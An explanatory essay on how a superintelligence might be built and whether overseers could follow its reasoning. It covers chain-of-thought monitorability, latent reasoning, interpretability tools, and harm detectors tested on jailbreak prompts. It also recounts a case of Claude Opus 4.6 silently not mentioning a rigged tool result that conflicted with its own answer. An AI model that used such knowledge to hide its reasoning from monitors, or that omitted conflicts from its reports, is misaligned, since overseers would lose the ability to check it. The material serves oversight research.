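# How a superintelligent AI might be built, and whether its overseers could see its reasoning

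## What it would mean to see a machine's reasoning

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers have proposed several ways of building one. Programmers might write it by hand, copy the workings of a human brain into software, or use artificial evolution to select among many candidate programs. They might also train a neural network on data, which is how companies make today's leading AI systems, or have earlier AI systems do much of the design work.

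These routes leave the builders with different knowledge of the result. Someone who writes a program line by line knows at least what each line does, while someone who trains a network knows which data went in and ends up with a very large file of numbers. The difference matters to overseers, meaning the people and tools that check what an AI system is doing and why. Overseers can often check a weaker system by redoing its work. They can do this much less with a system that outperforms them, so it becomes more important that they can follow how the system reached its answer. Does the choice of route determine whether overseers can follow a superintelligence's reasoning?

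Transparency here means how much overseers can learn from a system's internals or written reasoning about how it reaches its outputs. This depends first on what they can examine.

### Four kinds of access

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagined a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the algorithm never receives the applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when someone submits ten applications that human judges consider equally good, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

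Those ten applications test only behaviour. They show that the outcome varies with race, but not which piece of information the algorithm uses as a proxy for race, and they cover only the cases somebody thought to try. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the common view that such black-box testing can give some confidence that a system will behave as intended, but that a system open to human inspection can be checked in more ways.

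Inspecting the internals could reveal more in the bank's case. Suppose the algorithm is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that a program has derived from past loans. An auditor can trace the applicant's path through the branches and may find, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggested, that the tree uses addresses to pick out people who were born or used to live in poor areas. The tree is legible even though nobody wrote it by hand. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that finding the reason might prove nearly impossible with a complicated neural network or an evolved program. An auditor may have the whole file and still be unable to make sense of it. For neural networks, a research field called mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing understanding.

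Knowing how a program was designed may not be enough to predict what it will do. If a bank employee wrote the rule "refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income", that rule is the whole reason for the refusal. Programmers know less about the answers when the program searches for them. IBM's programmers wrote Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and understood its method very well, but as Bostrom and Yudkowsky pointed out, they could not predict its moves. If they had entered by hand what they thought was a good move for each position, the machine could have played no better than they did. They were instead justifiably confident that its moves would tend to steer the game towards a win.

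The remaining kind of access is reasoning that the system writes out. Many language models now produce a chain of thought, a text they write to themselves before they answer or act. A model assessing the mortgage might write that the applicant's old postcode has a high default rate and that it will therefore recommend refusal. An auditor needs no special training to read that. The text may still omit or misdescribe part of the computation that produced the answer, and researchers call how closely it matches that computation its faithfulness. Monitorability is a looser standard, which measures how well a reader of the text can tell what the model is doing or intends. A chain of thought that omits nine tenths of the computation but mentions the postcode is not very faithful, but it still gives the lawyer what she needs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025)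 base their case for reading such text on monitorability, and they propose it as one layer of safety among several.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a list that overlaps with these four: internal activations, chain of thought, external actions, and communication between AI systems. The list omits knowledge of the design, which makes sense for trained systems, since no one wrote their rules. Messages between AI systems fit under written reasoning if they are in words and under internals if they are strings of numbers.

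### Neural networks and their training

A neural network consists of many simple calculating units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Suppose a neuron in a loan network receives an applicant's income and debt in thousands of dollars, and its weights are 0.5 for income and −1 for debt. For an income of 60 and a debt of 10, the sum is 20. For the same income and a debt of 40, it is −10. A common choice of function leaves the 20 unchanged and turns the −10 into 0. The weights are the same for both applicants. The outputs, 20 and 0, are the neuron's activations, which are temporary numbers that the network computes for each input and then passes on.

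A reader might guess that this neuron tracks whether the applicant can afford the debt. Such guesses quickly get harder in higher layers, where a neuron may take in thousands of numbers, each already a mixture of other mixtures, and has no label. Engineers choose the architecture, the fixed plan of the parts and their connections, but not the weights. Training usually starts from random weights, and an algorithm then repeatedly nudges them in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network whose early layers may come to detect edges while deeper layers combine them into faces. These features emerge from training without a programmer specifying them.

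Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To predict such text well, the model has to use words like "debt" and "refuse" more or less as people do. This learned tendency is called a natural-language prior.

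Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and uses a different signal. The model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code runs. Suppose a loan model writes out its reasoning and then predicts whether a past borrower repaid. If developers reward only correct predictions, a clear or honest explanation receives no extra reward. As Korbak and colleagues describe it, this kind of training treats the chain of thought largely as it treats activations, changing the text according to how much it helps produce a rewarded answer without grading it directly. The model may keep using words as people ordinarily do, which pretraining encourages, but this kind of training doesn't require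 it to.

### One step of a transformer

Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer, or a variation on it. To follow one through a single step, suppose the input is "The applicant's debts exceed her income, so the bank should".

Software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a long list of numbers, which the network learned in training. These lists then pass through the network's layers, often several dozen. In a typical layer, an attention component lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions, so that the numbers at "should" can take in information from "debts" and "exceed". A second component then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

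At every position, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the query at "should" with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into proportions. If "exceed" matches strongly and "the" hardly at all, the layer adds a large share of the value from "exceed" and very little of the value from "the". Since the computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, the keys and values of old tokens never change when new ones arrive. The software therefore stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, instead of computing them again.

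After the last layer, the network has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, such as perhaps 60 per cent for "refuse", 25 per cent for "decline", and small amounts for thousands of others, and picks one token at random in those proportions. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again with that token as the next input.

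Two things carry over from one pass to the next. One is the token, which anyone can read, and the other is the cache, which holds many numbers that nobody reads directly. Because of the cache, the model doesn't start afresh from the words each time. But the cache has a limitation that matters a good deal for oversight. What the network stored at its tenth layer can feed only the tenth layer of a later pass, and from there the layers above. Korbak and colleagues centre their argument on the consequence that, in a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a token that the model has written out.

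### Serial and parallel computation

Why that should matter depends on the difference between two ways of doing a lot of work. To add 3, 5, 2 and 7, one person can compute 3 + 5 = 8 while another computes 2 + 7 = 9, and then either can add 8 and 9 to get 17. That takes three additions in two rounds. Eight numbers take three rounds, and a thousand take ten, if there are enough people. Work that people can do at the same time is called parallel.

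Suppose someone starts with the number 7, squares it, adds one, keeps only the last two digits, and repeats the process with the result. The first four results are 50, 1, 2, and 5. Each round needs the result of the previous one, so a second person can't speed up the work if the instructions are followed as given. This kind of computation is serial, and its length is the number of steps that must be done one after another.

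*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses the same idea to describe neural networks. It treats a computation as a circuit of simple operations and defines depth as the length of the longest path through the circuit. Adding four numbers has depth two. In the squaring example, there are only a hundred possible two-digit endings, so someone could prepare a table of all the final answers and look up the right one in a single step. Such a table would be impossibly large for problems of realistic size, so the definition rules out this shortcut by limiting the size of the circuit.

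A transformer does a lot of work in parallel within each layer, but the layers run one after another. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass allows only a limited number of dependent steps, however wide the network is. Some problems seem to need more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a standard mathematical form of planning, in which each choice affects the situation for the next. If some widely believed conjectures hold, no shallow circuit can solve it. When a transformer writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in, it gets another full set of layers to work with, and it leaves a token that an overseer can look at.

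An architecture can also let a model reason without writing anything, by feeding the network's internal state back into the network, which is called recurrence. Multi-step reasoning carried out in the network's activations is called latent reasoning. All four kinds of access remain possible in principle, but the written kind may reveal much less.

### Candidate answers

One possible answer is that how an AI is built determines how transparent its reasoning is. MIRI reported an early form of this in 2013 as part of the common view that logic-based systems are typically more transparent and that many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. A more recent form compares types of neural network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures to keep the reasoning readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield,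 Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of unwritten serial computation that a company could calculate before training, from the architecture, the training recipe and its plans for running the model. If this answer is right, developers make much of the decision about oversight when they design the system. It would then matter a great deal whether latent reasoning replaces reasoning in text, and the experts whom the UK AI Security Institute interviewed disagreed about whether it will.

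Another view is that training and research effort matter more than the route. Two transformers with identical architectures might write very different chains of thought if one developer rewarded brevity and the other left the text alone. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data as separate influences. Sheffield and colleagues partly concede the point, since they designed their measure to ignore ordinary reinforcement learning even where it makes the text illegible in practice. A model could therefore score well and still write nothing that a person can follow. Further research might also produce tools that make a currently illegible network legible without any change to its weights.

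The most pessimistic answer is that sufficiently capable systems are opaque however they are built. Deep Blue gives this some support, because it played too well for its programmers to predict its moves, even though they had written every line of its code. But people who cannot predict a result may still be able to follow the reasoning once they can read it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves allowed that inspecting a mind's design might verify that it was searching for solutions people would consider ethical, even if no one could foresee which solution it would find. The pessimistic answer therefore needs the stronger premise that a superintelligence's reasoning, even when honestly set out in words, would be too long or too strange for its overseers to judge. Overseers may use AI tools to read on their behalf, which could let them judge considerably more, but they would then need grounds for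 trusting the tools.

These answers are partly compatible. A system's architecture might limit what overseers could see, its training might determine how much of that they do see, and both might matter less as systems grow more capable. The disagreement is over which of these effects is large.

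## Routes imagined before deep learning, 1956 to 2014

The field of artificial intelligence took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. For about three decades afterwards, many researchers expected to build intelligence by writing knowledge as statements that a person could read, such as "the organism is a rod", and writing procedures for drawing conclusions from them. A superintelligence built this way would be a program whose makers had read every line, with enough knowledge and good enough methods of inference.

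### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, show what this approach could offer an overseer. MYCIN, which a Stanford University group built in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. Each of its several hundred rules had a premise and a conclusion. Under Rule 009, for instance, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule's certainty of 0.8 expresses how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise is definitely true.

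MYCIN worked backwards from goals. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which the goal is to identify a bacterium from a blood culture. Rule 009 does not apply because the bacterium is rod-shaped. Rule 003 could identify it, but only from its broader category, so finding the category becomes a new goal. Rule 037 could find the category. It says that if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then the organism probably belongs to the family *Enterobacteriaceae*. MYCIN already has the first three facts, so it asks the doctor whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

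When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN printed Rule 037 in English, separating the clauses it had already established from the one still open. A second WHY brought up Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to ask where a fact came from. For "facultative", MYCIN cited Rule 027, which gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8. For the staining result, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

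MYCIN drew these replies from a record of its own steps, so it needed no separate theory of what the program was doing. During the consultation it kept a history tree, which linked each goal to the rule that had raised it and noted whether each rule had succeeded. MYCIN answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. The programmers had built all the rules from 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so software could translate any rule into English by filling in the blanks. The certainties are also easy to check. MYCIN took the certainty of the weakest clause as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplied it by the rule's own certainty. With "facultative" at 0.8 and the other clauses certain, Rule 037 gives *Enterobacteriaceae* a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

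An explanation of this kind is faithful almost by construction, because it replays the steps that produced the answer.

### What the rules left out

A faithful replay of a program's rules can still leave out the reasons for them. In 1983, Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* described an attempt to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule was that a patient under eight should not receive tetracycline, because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule did not include that reason, so MYCIN could cite the rule but could not justify it.

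The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. It asked about alcoholism before steroids, for example, because alcoholism appeared in Rule 535 and steroids in Rule 543, and it tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. A rule's author might have had a good medical reason for putting one clause before another, but MYCIN did not record it. Clancey also found that some rules were there mostly to control when other rules ran, although they looked like the rest.

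These problems grow with the number of rules. A thousand rules make 499,500 pairs, and two rules can interact whenever one supplies a fact that the other uses, so a new rule may change conclusions that seem unrelated to it. An overseer can trace any one conclusion back through the rules that led to it, but reading the whole set is a poor way to predict the conclusion in an untested case.

The labour of writing rules also largely explains why expert systems stalled. Programmers had to question specialists field by field, but when Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't explain why the rules were correct. The finished program had no knowledge beyond its rules, so it could fail on an unusual case. Commercial enthusiasm faded around the end of the 1980s. Logical methods remained in use in safety-critical fields such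 as medicine, but in 2013 MIRI described them as far less widely applied than machine learning.

Clancey was later somewhat embarrassed that he had labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He decided it would have been more accurate to call them representations of what three particular doctors knew.

### Search, imitation and self-improvement

Other proposed routes to superintelligence spare the makers much of this labour, because they don't have to state the knowledge themselves.

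In evolutionary search, software generates many candidate programs, scores each one on a task, keeps the best, and randomly alters and recombines them to make new candidates. Natural selection produced human intelligence by a roughly similar process, so an artificial version with enough computing power might also reach human intelligence and then surpass it. The developers write the scoring test, but they needn't know how the winning program passes it. If the task is to double a number x, the search might settle on (3x − x) + 0 × (x² + 5). This formula is correct, and it's easy to see that the second half does nothing, but useless parts are much harder to spot in a long program. Melanie Mitchell wrote in a 1998 textbook, which MIRI quotes, that evolved programs often contain many irrelevant components, and that finding the part that solves the task is sometimes almost impossible.

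Whole brain emulation would copy an intelligence that already exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the procedure in a 2014 article for The Conversation. Technicians would preserve a human brain, cut it into thin slices and feed these through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would map the neurons and their connections in three dimensions. Programmers would combine the map with mathematical models of each type of neuron and run the result on a very large computer. Bostrom thought this would require very sophisticated equipment but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

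An emulation would start out about as intelligent as the person scanned but could think much faster. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than biological humans. Programmers could also modify an emulation more easily than a living brain.

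The makers would have every number in the emulation on disk but might still have little idea how it thinks. For this reason, MIRI called an emulation built with the knowledge of 2013 mostly a black box, but it expected neuroscience to advance a good deal before anyone built one, and even faster afterwards. Overseers could also ask an emulated person for her reasons and, as Eth suggests, use psychology and psychiatry to look for antisocial tendencies. People learn about each other's reasoning in roughly the same way, and she could lie or deceive herself just as they can.

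Brain-inspired or "neuromorphic" AI would borrow the brain's principles without copying any particular brain. In the article for The Conversation, Bostrom noted that scientists already knew a few of these principles, such as that the brain is a neural network, learns by reinforcement, and handles perception in a hierarchy. Someone who discovered a few more could perhaps build a working system without getting all the biological details right. Bostrom compared this to copying a classmate's exam answers, which probably takes less understanding than working them out.

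A seed program would be an AI that could improve its own code, with each version better at producing the next. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good called the possible result an intelligence explosion. The makers of a seed program might understand the first version completely, but they would not have written its successors. Bostrom hoped they could prove theorems about how the system would behave as its intelligence grew. Such proofs would matter because the makers' understanding of the original code might soon be out of date.

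### Bostrom's ranking

Bostrom compared the routes largely by how far each would force programmers to understand what they were building. In the article for The Conversation, he preferred a "top-down" mathematical approach, which works things out from first principles, to brain-inspired AI. He disliked both brain-inspired AI and evolutionary search because either could succeed without its makers fully understanding the result. With enough hardware, the makers could partly do without mathematical insight. He found it perhaps most attractive to improve human intelligence first, through genetic engineering and better institutions, so that a more competent generation would oversee the arrival of intelligent machines. He accepted that this might make the machines arrive sooner.

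In his book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, Bostrom compared AI designed from scratch, brain-inspired AI and emulation. In Eth's summary, brain-inspired AI is the most dangerous. It would be messier than designed AI, so harder to align with chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that an emulation might inherit from the person scanned. Bostrom was more hesitant about choosing between the other two but seemed to lean towards designed AI. He reasoned that designed AI would eventually be the most powerful kind, so humanity would have to survive its arrival anyway, and building emulations first would add another dangerous transition.

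Eth argues that emulation should come first, because fast-thinking copies of intelligent and ethical people would have a better chance than ordinary humans of designing a safe successor. But much of the research needed for emulation also helps brain-inspired AI. Bostrom expected attempts at emulation to produce brain-inspired AI before they succeeded, and Eth would speed up emulation only where this wouldn't happen.

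This ranking is by safety, which depends only partly on understanding the system. Emulation ranks above brain-inspired AI because of the values it might inherit, even though its makers could build it with very little understanding of how thought works. An overseer who cared only about following the system's reasoning might well rank emulation near the bottom, unless she was satisfied with asking it questions.

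Today's neural networks are also hard to classify. Bostrom's description of brain-inspired AI fits them fairly well, since they consist of simple connected units and often learn by reinforcement. Eth, however, treats machine learning as a path to AI built from the ground up. Language models fit neither classification well, because their developers neither worked out intelligence from first principles nor took much detail from biology. Bostrom's underlying reason applies to them whatever the label, because training can produce an ability that the developers couldn't have written down.

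### Transparent to inspection

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued for understandable systems on more everyday grounds. They wrote that when an algorithm takes over a decision with social consequences, it inherits the social requirements. They wanted such algorithms to be "transparent to inspection", predictable, and hard to manipulate, with a person responsible for failures. They gave the example of how frustrating it would be if every bank rejected an excellent loan application and nobody could find out why.

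They favoured Bayesian networks as well as decision trees for the same reason. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by probabilities. One for loans might link "lost job" to "missed payment", giving a 30 per cent chance of a missed payment for people who have lost a job and 5 per cent for everyone else. An auditor can read those figures and object to them.

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2013 post for MIRI, also listed reasons to doubt the common view it reported. A Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that correspond to no familiar concept is not necessarily clearer than a large neural network. The loan example is easy to read mainly because of the words "lost job" and "missed payment", and an auditor who found a link between variable 212 and variable 87 would learn very little. Muehlhauser thought a logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network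 with 200 nodes, but he was less sure when comparing 100,000 rules with 100,000 nodes. A user can at least query the network for the probability of a statement, which may not be possible with the rules.

Decision trees have a similar problem. A tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions along every path can have about a million endpoints. An auditor can still trace one applicant's path, which may be all a lawsuit requires, but she cannot read a million endpoints to find out how the bank treats people in general.

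What overseers can see may depend partly on their tools. Muehlhauser mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that American forces shot down partly because a warship's missile system had an unclear user interface. He wondered how much a well-designed interface could improve the transparency of different kinds of AI. He also pointed to methods, still primitive at the time, for extracting readable rules from neural networks. He took the common view to suggest that people could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque ones clearer. Some researchers have since designed neural networks with readable parts from the start.

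### Knowing a design and predicting what it does

People can know a system's design completely and still be unable to predict what it will do, as Deep Blue's programmers found with its chess moves. A more extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The whole definition fits into a line or two of mathematics. Roughly, AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

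Nobody can run AIXI, because it would need a physically impossible amount of computing power. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that running it would, as best anyone can tell, destroy the world. He could make that broad forecast because AIXI's definition clearly states what the agent would pursue, but the definition is almost no help in predicting its individual actions. A clear design does not make a system safe, although it may let people see the danger before they build it.

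Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson for AI that works across many fields. Engineers design a nuclear reactor to survive particular failures that they foresee, such as a stuck valve. Nobody can foresee every situation that a general AI will meet, so its overseers would have to verify its aims instead. They compared this to an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly but assures people that the design is very safe. They admitted that this sounds bad but found it hard to see what other guarantee was possible.

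The best such guarantee might be a mathematical proof, which is one reason Bostrom preferred the top-down route. Engineers already use formal verification, proving that a program meets a written specification, on flight controls, pacemakers and the cores of operating systems. The proof covers only what people thought to put in the specification, and specifying good behaviour for a superintelligence would be far harder than specifying it for a pacemaker. In a post for MIRI, Muehlhauser quotes the researcher John Fox's warning that real systems operate in environments where unpredictable events will occur. He also quotes Jonathan Bowen and Michael Hinchey on CICS, a software project often cited as a major success for these methods, where developers had applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

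### A simulated fly brain

Since 2014, brain emulation has advanced far enough to show what people learn by copying a brain and inspecting the copy. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines a brain emulation as a computational model that aims to match a brain's components and internal causes, not only its behaviour, at a chosen level of detail. Max Schons, who led the report, told the Allen Institute that emulation means replicating the architecture that produced the behaviour.

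The most complete simulation of this kind is of an adult fruit fly's brain. Biologists sliced and imaged the brain, and software and volunteers traced its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model with about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals while its charge slowly leaks away, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold.

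Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses on the map by a single constant, found by trial and error, and made the result positive for excitatory connections and negative for inhibitory ones. A neuron with twelve excitatory synapses onto another therefore excites it three times as strongly as a neuron with four.

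The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) credits this model with 91 per cent accuracy across 164 experimental predictions, which is impressive for such a crude method. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) accepts it as a genuine whole-brain model, although of a small nervous system and with highly simplified neurons. Simulating the roundworm *C. elegans* has not proved easier, even though the worm has only 302 neurons. BAAIWorm, a detailed simulation of the worm and its surroundings, models 136 of them.

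In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention by connecting Shiu's model to a virtual body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). The simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains much of this behaviour neuron by neuron. The dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, which excite a brain circuit that activates descending neurons. Descending neurons carry commands towards the body, and earlier experiments had linked these ones to grooming. Eon could explain this because biologists had spent decades finding out what the neurons do.

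Other parts of the behaviour do not come from the brain map. Walking comes from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. Eon Systems uses only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons to steer these controllers, and its engineers chose by hand how much effect each one has. The company calls the visual input somewhat "decorative", because it barely influences what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the builders can't use the model to explain why a hungry fly and a well-fed one respond differently to the same drop of sugar.

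Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a lifelike body can be misleading. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to the virtual body of a fly. They randomly connected signals from the fly's legs to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. They concluded that the exercise revealed nothing about either animal, arguing that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's nervous system because all the learning took place in the artificial network. The journal's editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analyses.

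Shiu's original predictions did not depend on a trained body, so the sphinx doesn't undermine them. But it makes a convincing video weak evidence that the simulated brain is producing the behaviour. A newer fly map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord, and may eventually let researchers replace some of the artificial links. In September 2026, Mineault still considered a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome a research-grade problem.

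A human brain is much further off. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would take up to 17 years, with human proofreading alone costing $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, and that the first human brain will likely run on a computer within the next few decades. But a map may explain less about a human brain than about a fly's. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives much of what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, so a human map could leave out much of what the person had learned.

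## Trained networks and the effort to reverse-engineer them, 2012 to 2026

Since 2012, artificial neural networks have displaced nearly every other approach to AI. Their developers, unlike people who map a brain, have the exact strength of every connection on disk. They can also record every activation, rerun the network on the same input, and change any number to see how the output changes, but trained networks are still hard to interpret.

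### Why training replaced hand design

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest to label photographs. The network could make five guesses for each photograph, and all five were wrong about 15 per cent of the time. The runner-up, which relied on image features that people had designed, failed about 26 per cent of the time. Within a few years almost every serious entrant used a neural network.

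Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that this was the usual pattern. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but the system eventually stops improving. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that can keep using more computing power. In chess, massive search beat Kasparov while many researchers were still trying to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat ones built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

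The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people still contributed a good deal. Krizhevsky's network, for instance, had a structure that helped it recognise an object anywhere in the picture, so it didn't have to learn this from examples.

But in a trained network, the counterpart of MYCIN's rules is somewhere in the weights, and people don't design it. Nobody knows how to write rules that reliably tell a husky from a wolf, so developers can write a program that searches for weights that do it. If the search succeeds, they have a working algorithm that nobody has read.

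### More features than neurons

One way to start reverse-engineering a network is to pick a single neuron, run many inputs through the network, and see which inputs activate that neuron most. Sometimes these inputs share a single clear feature, such as curves, but often they don't. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

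The leading explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activations across many neurons. Suppose a tiny network has only two neurons, whose activations can be negative, but has to keep track of three features of a text:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 1 | 0 |
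| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Baseball | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's row, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. For a French text, the check for French gives (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1. The checks for legal language and baseball both give about −0.5, which becomes 0. For a French legal text, the rows for the two features add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87. The checks give about 0.5 for French, 0.5 for legal language and 0 for baseball. These signals are weaker but still correct. If all three features occur together, the activations cancel out and the network detects none of them.

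This works well if features rarely occur together, and most features are absent from most texts. But an auditor who looks only at neuron 1 will see −0.5 for both French and baseball. Large models have thousands of numbers at each position, so they have room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another. Researchers have to find these directions to read such a network.

### Lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders

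At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for each possible next token. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied this last step early, to the residual stream of a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens. For the unfinished sentence about the bank, the logit lens might show "refuse" among the highest-scoring tokens already at layer 40 of a 60-layer model.

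A researcher uses a probe to detect one chosen property of a text from the network's activations. She collects texts with and without the property and records the activations for each as a list h. She then fits a direction w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b is high for texts with the property and low for the others. In the toy network, a probe for French could use the French row of the table as its direction. Probes take little compute and are often accurate. But each one covers only a single property that somebody thought to test for, and it may pick up information that the network contains but never uses.

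A sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once and needs no labels. It is a small network that turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a common version, training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

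The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty on the total strength of all the features, so training favours solutions that use few features at a time, and λ sets how strongly. Developers also limit the length of each direction in W₂, because otherwise training could shrink f and enlarge W₂ to avoid the penalty. In the toy network, h has two numbers and f could have three. For a French text, the accurate solution with the smallest penalty is to turn on the French feature and leave the other two at zero.

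An autoencoder for a large model may have millions of unlabeled features. A person or another AI model has to work out what each one means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

### Tracing one answer

Researchers build attribution graphs to explain how features produce an answer, since knowing which features are active isn't enough. For one output, they estimate how much each feature affects later features and the output. They make these estimates using gradients, which measure how much one number changes when another changes slightly. The graph shows features as points and their estimated effects as arrows.

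In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph to investigate a puzzling answer from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A user had asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

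In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the question, before it used the tool. When the model wrote its answer, its attention layers drew on both this early result and the tool's output, where an "ends in 92" feature was active. The early result had the stronger effect. The model had therefore worked out the sum in advance, and its own result in effect overrode the tool's. Someone who saw only the answer might have guessed that the model had ignored the tool's output.

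That is a real explanation of a kind that no behavioural test could give, but it covers one answer to one question.

### A practical test for sparse autoencoders

By 2025 interpretability researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. Some hoped that the features these autoencoders found were the concepts a network really uses, but nobody has a list of those concepts to check the features against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting when a user's request has a harmful purpose.

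They used a version of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights, and trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set. They thought autoencoders might have an advantage here because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

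An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training set. One that used about 20 features fit the training set and handled similar prompts well, but it did distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

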